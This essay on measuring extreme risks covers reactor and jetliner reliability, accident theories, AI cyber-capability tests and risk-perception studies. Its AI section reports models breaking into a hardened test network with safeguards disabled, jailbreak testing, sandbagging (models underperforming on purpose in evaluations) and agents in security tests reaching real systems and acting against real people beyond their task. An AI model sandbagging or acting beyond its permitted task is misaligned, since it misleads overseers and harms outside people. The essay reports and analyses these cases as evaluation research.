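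Concorde is something like a test of Downer's theory. It flew more than twice as fast as other jetliners, and needed new wings, new alloys and a nose that moved so that the pilots could see the runway. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights. One crash is too few to give a reliable rate, but if the risk of a fatal crash had been 1 in 10 million per flight, the chance of having any in that many flights would have been about 1 in 200. Concorde was probably a good deal more dangerous than ordinary jetliners, as the theory predicts.

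The Boeing 737 MAX is a harder case. It was a modified version of an aircraft that airlines had flown for half a century, but two crashed in 2018 and 2019 after new software repeatedly pushed their noses down. In January 2024 another lost a section of its fuselage in flight, apparently because someone had left out some bolts. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, calls these failures avoidable and blames a change in the company's culture. But he concedes that regulators can never perfectly define a "light modification". Littlewood and Strigini had warned in 1993 that nobody could measure how similar two pieces of software were, so a good record with one might be little evidence about the next.

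### Too few reactors, too many designs

In 2011 the world had roughly 400 working commercial reactors. If each had run for 55 years without a serious accident, their combined record would be 22,000 years of operation. By the 3/n rule, that record would show only that the chance of a serious accident was probably below 1 in 7,000 a year for each reactor. It would not be enough to confirm the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate of 1 core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation.

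Reactors also differ from one another far more than jetliners do. Some use ordinary water for cooling, others heavy water or gas. Each type has several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to the local risk of floods and earthquakes. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts repeatedly said that the accidents had little bearing on reactors of other designs. Downer points out that if accidents at other plants don't count as evidence, accident-free years at those plants shouldn't count either. The variety also makes it harder to learn from experience. Engineers now know not to put every backup generator underground, but a discovery about one plant's pipes may not apply to another plant.

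The accident record looks worse than the calculations. Downer cites an estimate of one serious meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, nearly seven times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s rate. The comparison is rough, because the study examined two American plants and the record covers many kinds of reactor. The observed rate also depends on whether Fukushima counts as one meltdown or three. Still, showing that an estimate was too optimistic can take far less operating experience than confirming a very low one.

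Downer therefore thinks governments should pay more attention to what would happen if a reactor melted down, even when the calculated chance is tiny. At the time of Fukushima, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fallout models extended only 50 miles from a plant. American evacuation plans were mainly for small leaks, and operators often built several reactors on one site, where an accident at one could endanger the others.

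### Were the warnings there?

In the 1970s, the British sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters and found that people had overlooked warnings before each one, so in principle someone could have prevented them. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer 2010) contrasts this view with that of Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents give no useful warning. Small faults are common in any large system, and occasionally several combine in a way that nobody has imagined. Perrow thought this most likely in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads too quickly for people to stop it.

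Very unlikely combinations of failures can matter because there are so many of them. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 166 million possible groups of three. If each group has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing together in a given year, the chance that at least one group will do so is about 15 per cent. Most of these triple failures might be harmless, but engineers cannot study all 166 million.

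Perrow's main example is Three Mile Island. In his account, each fault was ordinary: moisture from a blocked filter closed some valves, the backup valves were already shut, and a tag hanging from a switch covered the light that would have alerted the operators. But the *Reactor Safety Study* had warned of this general type of accident, and engineers can guard against a type of accident without foreseeing every way it might begin. Perrow himself thought only a small minority of accidents were unavoidable in his sense.

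Researchers centred on the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that one strategy these high-reliability organisations shared was redundancy, the use of backups. Perrow objected that backups also make a system more complicated. He thought the space shuttle had so many that even its designers could not fully predict what it would do. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who shares many of Perrow's views, found that false signals from safety devices and backups in America's missile-warning system had nearly started nuclear wars.

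The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. A well-run aircraft carrier is good evidence that organisations can prevent many accidents, but it provides little evidence about the rarest ones. Similarly, two nuclear powers have faced each other for about 75 years without an accidental war, but by the 3/n rule that record alone is consistent with a chance of such a war of up to 4 per cent a year.

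Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied how NASA became used to warnings about the space shuttle. Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because a rubber O-ring failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket. O-rings had come back damaged from earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes how NASA's engineers gradually came to accept this damage as normal, which she calls the "normalization of deviance". All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely, which must have been reassuring, but 24 safe flights are too few to rule out a risk of more than 1 in 10 per flight.

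Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, suggests another reading of Vaughan's evidence. Complicated machines never behave exactly as their designers predict, so on this reading the engineers could not have known which oddity would be fatal. That argument holds for many oddities but is less convincing for the O-rings. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching because they feared that cold weather would stiffen these seals. They couldn't prove that the launch would be unsafe, and managers went ahead.

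Downer adds a further kind of disaster, the epistemic accident, in which a system fails because its designers had good reasons for a belief that was false. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. The industry already knew that flaws in early 737s could cause cracks. But it expected the cracks to grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them, and the designers had divided the skin into small panels so that any tear would stop early. Neither safeguard worked, because engineers had misunderstood how the metal would weaken in salty air around certain rivets. (Official investigators also blamed the airline's maintenance, so the accident may have been less unavoidable than Downer suggests.)

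Unlike Perrow's accidents, an epistemic accident can come from a single mistake, and it can happen again until someone corrects that mistake. It also teaches engineers something new, which is why investigating crashes has helped aviation so much. Downer thinks Fukushima was partly an epistemic accident, because its builders relied on the best seismology of their day when they planned for tsunamis. He admits that the science had arguably advanced before 2011, in which case the plant's owners and regulators did have a warning.

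### "Most of our stuff works most of the time"

Edward Constant, a historian of technology, made this remark in 1999 in reply to scholars who dwell on the uncertainty of tests. Walter Vincenti had argued in 1990 that engineers want useful results more than truth, and that philosophical puzzles about knowledge rarely hinder their work. Downer agrees that this is true of most engineering. People have built pocket computers and reusable rockets without first solving the problem of relevance.

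He replies that extreme reliability is different, because even a small doubt matters. Suppose that an engineer calculates a failure rate of one in a billion hours, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis is wrong and the true rate is one in 100,000. The overall rate is then:

(0.99 × 1/1,000,000,000) + (0.01 × 1/100,000) ≈ 1/10,000,000

A 1 per cent doubt has made the estimated risk about 100 times higher. A similar doubt about an ordinary product that fails once in 1,000 hours would usually change the estimate very little.

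Constant also coined the phrase "recursive practice", which Downer borrows for the way engineers learn from failures and improve their designs. Both agree that this is how engineers make things reliable, and it works well when people can tolerate the failures. During the 1991 Gulf War, a timing error of 0.0001 per cent in the software of an American Patriot missile battery apparently stopped it from firing at an incoming Iraqi missile that killed 28 soldiers. Engineers had already found the error, but the corrected software arrived a day after the attack.

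Where a failure would do too much harm, designers can sometimes avoid having to show that any single system has an extremely low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini describe British guidance that told the nuclear industry never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times a reactor needed it. About 30,000 realistic trials without a failure would support a claim of 1 in 10,000. Any further safety has to come from separate equipment, and engineers must still judge whether the same event could disable both the software and that equipment.

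## Can the risks of advanced AI be measured?

A frontier AI model has no parts with known failure rates, such as pumps or valves, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to count. People who want to measure its risks therefore test what it can do, calculate how its abilities could lead to harm, or ask experts what they expect. Test results are the easiest of these to check, but they give the least direct estimate of harm.

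### Twelve break-ins in twelve runs

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from its hardest test of AI hacking ability so far. The test uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network for models to attack. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new range has strong security, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. In April, AISI had reported the first model to break into a small, weakly defended network.

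The institute tested three OpenAI models on the new range. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive wrote that they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

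Twelve runs are enough to show that a model can do something. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range were 75 per cent, it would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding in all 12. Twelve failures would be much weaker evidence that a model cannot do something. A model that succeeds 1 time in 10 will fail 12 runs in a row about 28 per cent of the time, and a real attacker can keep trying.

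Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do. The institute thinks better software around the models, a bigger budget or a human guiding them could improve the results. A model might even do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, a problem that engineers testing jet engines don't face. A capability evaluation is therefore better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out.

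### Safeguards off, no defenders

The institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public use. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other differences from a real attack. The range had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to signs of a break-in. A mistake in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended, and they had one narrow goal. The network was small and had no real users, which may have made the test harder in some ways, since real companies have forgotten equipment and employees who make mistakes.

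The test measured a hazard, like the amount of chlorine in the waterworks tank, but the risk also depends on safeguards, like the tank's valve. OpenAI measures one of its safeguards with jailbreak tests, which are designed to trick a model into giving help that it should refuse. The company's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in these tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

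The 91.5 per cent figure does not measure how much of the danger the safeguards remove. Someone who needs only one answer can ask again in different words, while someone who needs fifty in a row may never get them all. But a trick that works once may work for all fifty, because the refusals would then share a cause of failure, like two pumps on the same power supply. Testing the model with its safeguards off shows how much danger would remain if one trick defeated them every time, or if someone stole the model.

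The choice of test also affects the result. The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on a different set of problems, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a less dramatic change. Success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy problems, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category. On the institute's range the same two models had scored zero and 100 per cent. Both tests show a large improvement, but the size of the jump depends on where the testers set the difficulty. (GPT-6 Astra did better on Irregular's hard problems than on its medium ones, so a human idea of difficulty may not suit a model very well.)

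Reports of real attacks are more direct evidence of harm. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that software makers were fixing weaknesses at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The agency found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, largely with widely available hacking software and "cheap, capable open models" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

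The harm the agency described therefore came mostly from ordinary tools and poor security. The Zero Energy result, by contrast, is evidence that good security may not stop the best models if nobody is watching the network. This gives companies a good reason to watch their networks, but they can't use it to predict how many attacks to expect, because that also depends on who can use such a model and what those people want.

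### Is the danger in the model or in its use?

*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that AI developers and many regulators are wrong to start with a dangerous ability and then trace how it might cause harm. It proposes starting with the harm and looking for everything that contributes to it, including people, organisations and public services as well as software. STS scholars call such a combination a sociotechnical system.

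The essay uses Hurricane Katrina as an example. After the levees broke, the response concentrated on flood control and produced a $14.5 billion system. But failing infrastructure and weakened public services had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths, and better levees do not repair those. Chatbots are another example. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, but the training can become less effective during a long conversation, and some users have reported harm to their mental health. A tester who sends one request at a time could miss this. Carmakers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their cars even if the contract forbids it, and the essay argues that AI companies should do the same.

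*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for looking at the model. One model can help with cyberattacks, weapons and disinformation, so changing it may reduce many risks at once. The paper also argues that for some severe risks, including misalignment, the businesses and people who use a model would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the worst harm.

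A test of a model alone seems to reveal less about a risk the more that risk depends on the model's surroundings. A break-in that security staff would notice in an hour is a very different danger from one that nobody notices for a month, and a test without security staff can't distinguish them. But if a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, that ability would be alarming in almost any surroundings. The essay says that model evaluations are insufficient on their own, which the other side could accept. In practice, the two sides disagree mostly about who should assess the risks and where to spend the effort.

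### From a test score to a yearly loss

Most developers' safety frameworks set limits on what a model can do. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that these limits apply to a source of risk, not to the risk itself. They propose a way to estimate the harm and have tried it most thoroughly on computer crime, where they measure harm in dollars.

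They first choose scenarios, each combining a kind of attacker, a target and a method. Their categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small number that are plausible and mostly familiar from past crimes. For each scenario they estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step of the attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They make these estimates first for attackers who use little or no AI, relying heavily on statistics and past cases.

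Experts then judge how AI would change the estimates. They look at a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, arranged by difficulty. They might estimate how likely a criminal gang would be to succeed at one step if it had a model that could solve a certain task but nothing harder. Each expert gives a best guess and a range. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and calculates the yearly loss each time, which produces a range of possible losses.

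Here is an invented example of the calculation. Suppose that 100 gangs each attempt 10 attacks a year. An attack has three steps, and a gang that reaches each step has a 1/2, 1/5 and 1/10 chance of completing it. A successful attack costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is:

100 × 10 × (1/2 × 1/5 × 1/10) × $1 million = $10 million a year

Now suppose that an AI model lets each gang attempt 20 attacks, and raises the three chances to 3/5, 2/5 and 1/4:

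100 × 20 × (3/5 × 2/5 × 1/4) × $1 million = $120 million a year

The loss is 12 times higher, although no single figure rose by more than two and a half times. Errors multiply in the same way. If all six figures in the second calculation were twice as high as they should be, the result would be 64 times too high. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but an expert who overrates AI will probably overrate it at every step. The example also keeps the number of gangs at 100, but a crime that has become six times more likely to succeed would probably attract more criminals. Murray and colleagues admit that their own models leave out this connection.

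Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the methods that engineers use for reactors. Assessors look for hazards by going through a model's abilities, its knowledge and what it has access to. They then trace chains of causes forward and backward, much as engineers do with event trees and fault trees, and record their reasoning in a workbook. To estimate the likelihood of a harmful scenario, they multiply three probabilities:

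P(harmful scenario) = P(ability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

The risk estimates are ranges that span orders of magnitude. Giving such a range is more honest than giving a precise figure, but a regulator with a strict limit may find that the range extends well above and below it.

Both methods use the structure of reactor risk assessment but lack its records of failed pumps and valves. Murray and colleagues did test whether their reviewers were paying attention, by falsifying 3 of the 12 estimates they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one expert, and the estimates concerned crime without AI. Nobody has comparable experience of crime involving a model that did not exist a year ago. The team also used AI models in place of experts, and the models' estimates agreed closely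 with those of one of two human groups.

The calculations also depend on capability evaluations. If testers have underestimated what a model can do, the risk estimate for every scenario that uses their result will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that an honest estimate of this possibility would outweigh everything else in the calculation. They also think they have probably underestimated the total risk where a few enormous losses could make up much of it. Misalignment scenarios have no gangs to count and no past losses without AI to use as a baseline, so an analyst would have to guess how often a model might act against its developer's wishes.

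Still, people can notice when a calculation is wrong. One of the team's models predicts that once AI models have mastered a benchmark called BountyBench, there will be a substantial rise in ransomware attacks in which criminals steal a victim's data as well as locking it. If the rise doesn't come, the team will have to revise its estimates. A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase crime is much harder to disprove. The method can also show which step stops most attacks, and, as with reactors, that finding may be right even if the total is badly wrong.

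### What 272 experts expected

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, they read each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can change their own answers. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three.

The study covered 24 risks. Experts rated the severity only of those they said they knew about, so the number of answers for each risk varied from 34 to 163. For each one they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would carry on as before, and once on the assumption that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Four of the risks that the experts rated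 most severe were:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The average estimate was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual, and at least 5 per cent for all 24 even with pragmatic efforts.

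These figures are easy to misread because a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to something like democracy or privacy. An expert who gave a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from unemployment, for example, may have been thinking mainly of financial losses. If the thresholds for deaths and financial losses were equivalent, a death would be worth only $100,000. Saeri and colleagues accept that their thresholds may not match. They had planned to set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

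The figures also cannot be added up to give an overall probability, which depends on how the catastrophes are connected. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 85 per cent if they were independent, but 10 per cent if they could only happen together. The researchers did not ask for an overall probability, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably connected.

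The experts may also have been more worried than their colleagues. Some volunteered through a public form, and of the 826 whose invitations the researchers could track, only a fifth completed the survey. People who study a danger may have taken up the subject because it worried them. The experts still disagreed sharply about the worst outcomes after seeing each other's answers. For weapons and cyberattacks, the study gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 15.1 to 27.5 per cent. That interval describes uncertainty about the average opinion of experts like these, and the uncertainty about the catastrophe itself is presumably much larger.

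### Should governments use the probabilities?

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against basing policy on estimates of AI's existential risk, by which they mainly meant human extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from what they know about asteroids. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no comparable theory, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor object to burdensome restrictions whose justification depends on a number that reasonable people can reject, though they do not think governments should ignore the danger.

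Many forecasters reply that some people are demonstrably better than others at judging probabilities. Forecasting tournaments identify these people by scoring their predictions, and the best are called "superforecasters". The same forecasters add that a government that does nothing about AI is also judging the odds, and that a written probability at least lets others see and dispute that judgement.

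Forecasters with a good record on ordinary questions may not be as reliable on very unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance, and another gives each a chance of 1 in 10,000. The probability that none of the disasters happens is 37 per cent on the first forecaster's estimates and 99 per cent on the second's. If none happens, the result favours the second forecaster by less than 3 to 1, although their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

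Experts and superforecasters disagree about the risks of AI. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 per cent. Saeri and colleagues report that tournament estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 run from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, far below their own panel's figures. Those tournaments counted only catastrophes that killed about 800 million people, so the figures are hard to compare. Saeri and colleagues also say that their panel's answers are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms, which is the difference between a 2 per cent risk and a 20 per cent risk.

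Saeri and colleagues describe their results as a summary of what experts believe, not as "calibrated real-world frequencies". Yet they say that many risk rules would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe as intolerable, and call for urgent action on that basis. This argument holds only if the figures are roughly right, and the study gives little reason to think they are. The study is better evidence about priorities, since experts who all overestimate the chance of catastrophe may still be right that weapons are a greater danger than, say, fraud.

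Governments can sometimes act without settling the dispute. A measure that costs $1 billion and halves the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is worth its price if the chance was above 0.2 per cent to begin with. If the measure costs $50 billion, the initial chance has to be above 10 per cent. Many people on both sides might support the first measure, but justifying the second requires the kind of probability estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

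### Would the jetliner method work?

Downer argued that jetliners are safe because airlines fly many similar aircraft for a long time, manufacturers change designs slowly, and investigators learn from crashes. AI meets some of these conditions surprisingly well.

People use popular models so heavily that evidence about common failures builds up quickly. By the 3/n rule, if a billion conversations pass without a certain kind of harm, the chance per conversation is probably below 3 in a billion. For catastrophes, the relevant measure is how long the model has been in use. Six months without a catastrophe show only that a model probably causes fewer than six a year. Fifty models with six months each would lower the limit to 12 per cent a year for each model, but only if the models are similar enough for their records to be combined.

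Copies of a single model are more alike than any two aircraft, so what testers learn about one copy applies to the others. But the copies also share any flaw, and a million of them could go wrong in the same way on the same day. The settings in which they are used vary much more. One copy may answer questions about recipes while another has access to a company's bank account, and a good record in the first job is little evidence that the model will be safe in the second.

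AI most clearly fails the condition of slow change. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra always did, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in little more than a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took. Anyone who had predicted the newer models' results from GPT-5.6 Sol's would have been wrong. Murray and colleagues note that some of the best evidence, such as experiments comparing people working with and without AI, applies to only one model and is soon out of date. Reports of past incidents are scarce and may reveal little about how a new model will behave.

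Researchers learn from accidents. During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The UK institute reported its own incident in August. It had given AI agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and in a few runs they acted against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By October it could resume most of its work. Restricted access and live monitoring should also help with the next model, much as rounded windows helped with the next jetliner, but the institute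 will have to find out again what that model can do.

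## Why do experts and the public rate the same risks differently?

A government with an accurate estimate of a risk still needs to know whether people will accept it. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, looked for the answer in historical records. People had lived with cars, mines and power stations for decades. He thought that by comparing the deaths from each with its benefits, analysts could work out how much risk the public would accept from something new. Economists call such evidence revealed preferences because it comes from what people have done rather than what they say.

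According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, the method assumes that society has found an "essentially optimum" balance of risk and benefit by trial and error. Starr concluded that the risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as eating food preservatives.

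Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, tried to reproduce these results from Starr's own data. The cube rule came partly from miners' wages, which rose with the danger of the work. When Otway and Cohen subtracted the basic wage a miner would earn even without danger, the remaining pay rose roughly in proportion to risk. Starr's line for involuntary risks depended on four points, one of which had no measured benefit. Without that point, the best fit was a sixth power. The refitted lines for voluntary and involuntary risks crossed, so no single ratio could separate them. The benefits were also uncertain, as Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen found an equally reasonable method that gave about $100.

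The assumption of balance would have been wrong even with better data. People who worked with asbestos before 1959 did not accept the risk of mesothelioma, because nobody had established the link, but Starr's method would count their deaths as part of a risk that society had accepted. Attitudes also change, and a record of deaths does not show how dangerous people thought an activity was when they took it up. Starr was more careful than many who cited him, and called the article a "tentative attempt" in a letter he sent out with it.

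### Seventy-six people and thirty dangers

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues, including Paul Slovic, published a study in which they asked 76 people directly about the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and their husbands. Some judged how much risk each activity posed to society and others how much benefit it brought. Everyone then said whether the present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be.

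The participants thought half of the risks were too high, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that society has already reached an optimum. They also saw little connection between how dangerous an activity was and how useful it was. But the researchers calculated that people would accept somewhat more risk from more beneficial activities, as Starr had argued.

Participants also rated each activity on nine scales: whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon the harm follows, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how much control people have, how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, how much people dread it, and how likely an accident is to be fatal. Many of the answers were related. For example, when people called an activity voluntary, they usually also called it controllable and well known. The researchers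 used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind many related answers, and found that two dimensions accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation.

Researchers now call these dimensions dread risk and unknown risk. Hazards high in dread risk seem catastrophic, deadly and beyond people's control. Hazards high in unknown risk are new, with delayed effects that neither scientists nor the people exposed understand well. Nuclear power scored very high on both.

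Slovic brought this and later research together in a 1987 article in *Science*, *Perception of Risk*. The League's members had ranked nuclear power first among the 30 risks, and a group of experts had ranked it 20th. The rankings differed partly because the two groups meant different things by "risk". The experts' ratings closely followed estimates of yearly deaths. When researchers asked lay people to estimate yearly deaths, their answers came fairly close to the technical figures. But when lay people rated "risk", they also considered factors such as the chance of a catastrophe and the threat to future generations.

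Suppose one technology kills 100 people every year, and another usually kills nobody but has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 10,000. Both kill 100 people a year on average. An expert who measures risk by expected deaths will rate them the same, while someone who particularly fears catastrophes will rate the second as worse. Neither has made a mistake in arithmetic. The person who fears catastrophes also has a practical reason for caution, because a 1 in 100 chance is much harder to check than a steady yearly toll.

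### The same list in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with the same 30 items and nearly the same instructions. They recruited 83 Americans in August 2013 through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and dropped eight who had not read the instructions. Of the other 75 people, 33 judged risks and 42 judged benefits.

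The order of the risks had hardly changed in 35 years. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.83 for risks and 0.91 for benefits, where 1 would mean an identical order. Two factors again explained most of the variation in the nine scales (84 per cent this time). Nuclear power was still near the top for perceived risk, behind only handguns, but had fallen to tenth on the unknown dimension.

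Other results from 1978 did not replicate. The participants in 2013 were no more willing to accept a high risk from a beneficial activity than from a useless one. They considered 66 per cent of the risks acceptable, compared with 40 per cent in 1978. They rated handguns the most dangerous item on the list but hardly wanted them to be any safer. Most surprisingly, the more unknown a risk was, the less dangerous they thought it was.

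This last result probably depends on which items were on the list. Food colouring scored high on the unknown factor and smoking scored low, but people sensibly thought smoking was more dangerous. In 2013 the factor also partly reflected how unlikely an activity was to kill anyone, so we wouldn't expect people to treat a high score as a sign of danger. Nothing on the list was new by then, and participants thought scientists understood nearly all of it well. The replication is therefore good evidence that people's ranking of familiar dangers is stable, but weak evidence about how they react to a new technology.

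Both studies were small and averaged people's answers, which can hide disagreement among the public. People in the 2013 study agreed with one another less than the League's members had, perhaps because they were a more varied group.

### What an accident reveals

Like Farmer, some analysts have tried to allow for the public's fear of large accidents. They count the harm to society from an accident that kills N people as N^α, with α greater than 1. If α is 1.5, one accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Slovic and his colleagues doubted that any such formula could work. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, and experts expected few if any later cancers. A formula based on deaths would put the harm close to zero, yet the accident changed the whole nuclear industry.

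They suggested that an accident also matters as a signal of trouble to come. A train crash that kills many people may cause little lasting alarm, because people know roughly how often trains crash. An accident in a new or poorly understood system may mean the danger is much greater than experts had said.

This reaction can be rational. The *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure implied only about a 3 per cent chance of a melt in the years that reactors had run before Three Mile Island. At a rate of one melt per 1,000 years of reactor operation, the chance was 48 per cent. Someone unsure which rate was right would have reason, after a single accident, to favour the higher rate by about 15 to 1.

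People can also misread a signal. After someone poisoned bottles of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982, the public seemed to worry about other over-the-counter medicines, but not about foods that a poisoner could have reached just as easily. The psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky suggested that people extend their fear to whatever seems similar. They also wondered whether some of the opposition to nuclear reactors arose because nuclear power resembles nuclear war, in which case that part of the opposition was unrelated to reactor safety.

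### Who chooses the dangers, and who chooses the questions

Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky thought psychologists had focused too much on individual minds. In their cultural theory of risk, people single out the dangers that help justify their way of organising social life. Supporters of hierarchy mostly trust established institutions to manage technology, and worry more about war or disorder. People who prefer free markets worry about whatever would harm trade. Egalitarian groups distrust both big business and government, and tend to single out dangers they can blame on those institutions, such as pollution. These groups have few ranks or salaries to keep members, so a common threat also helps hold them together.

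The theory helps explain why people with the same information can fear different things. It is hard to test, though, because most people belong to several kinds of institution. An engineer may work in a strict hierarchy and spend her weekends with an egalitarian campaign group, and the theory does not make clear which should shape her view of pesticides.

STS scholars object instead that the surveys take the experts' framing for granted. The researchers chose the 30 items and the nine scales, and told the participants who judged risk to consider the chance of dying. Someone who opposed nuclear power because she distrusted its regulator had no way to say so. Brian Wynne, a British sociologist, found that sheep farmers had reasons of this kind for doubting government scientists. In 1982 Harry Otway, who had tested Starr's figures, and a colleague argued that disputes about risk are often about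 whether the institutions that make the decisions are legitimate and whether they distribute the dangers and benefits fairly. They argued that surveys of perception help to hide this.

There is some evidence that the choice of scales affects what studies find. When Johnson and Tversky asked people how similar pairs of hazards were, the results differed from those the scales produced. People grouped homicide with war and terrorism, for instance, although its ratings on the scales were very different from theirs. But open-ended questions also have problems. In another study, people judged nuclear power similar to other electric power, perhaps only because both produce electricity.

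Slovic and colleagues replied that surveys can challenge official assumptions as well as support them. For example, their own work gave critics of expert authority evidence that lay people were often using a different definition of risk, rather than being ignorant as officials had assumed. Later surveys also asked whether the people who bear a risk receive the benefits. Adding a scale meets part of the objection, but researchers still have to think of the right one.

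### Do public fears waste money?

Stephen Breyer and the law professor Cass Sunstein think that much of the gap between experts and the public comes from the public's mistakes, and that these mistakes lead to deaths by directing money to the wrong risks. If the gap were only a difference in values, a democratic government might follow the public.

Breyer's best-known example is a waste dump in New Hampshire. Workers had already removed most of the pollution, and removing the rest would cost about $9.3 million. Children could already safely eat a little of the soil on 70 days a year, and the extra work would raise this to 245 days. But the site was a swamp where no children played. Sunstein stresses that people frightened by a vivid danger often ignore how unlikely it is. He wants agencies to compare costs and benefits partly as a check on such fears.

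*Risk Within Reason* similarly argues that society overreacts to unlikely but striking dangers, such as traces of cancer-causing chemicals, and to frontier technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, while it does too little about cars and diet. As a hypothetical example, if $100 million spent on a trace chemical saves 2 lives, and the same money spent on safer roads saves 100, choosing the chemical saves 98 fewer lives. People may reasonably care more about a death from a danger they could not avoid, but they would have to care 50 times as much to justify this choice.

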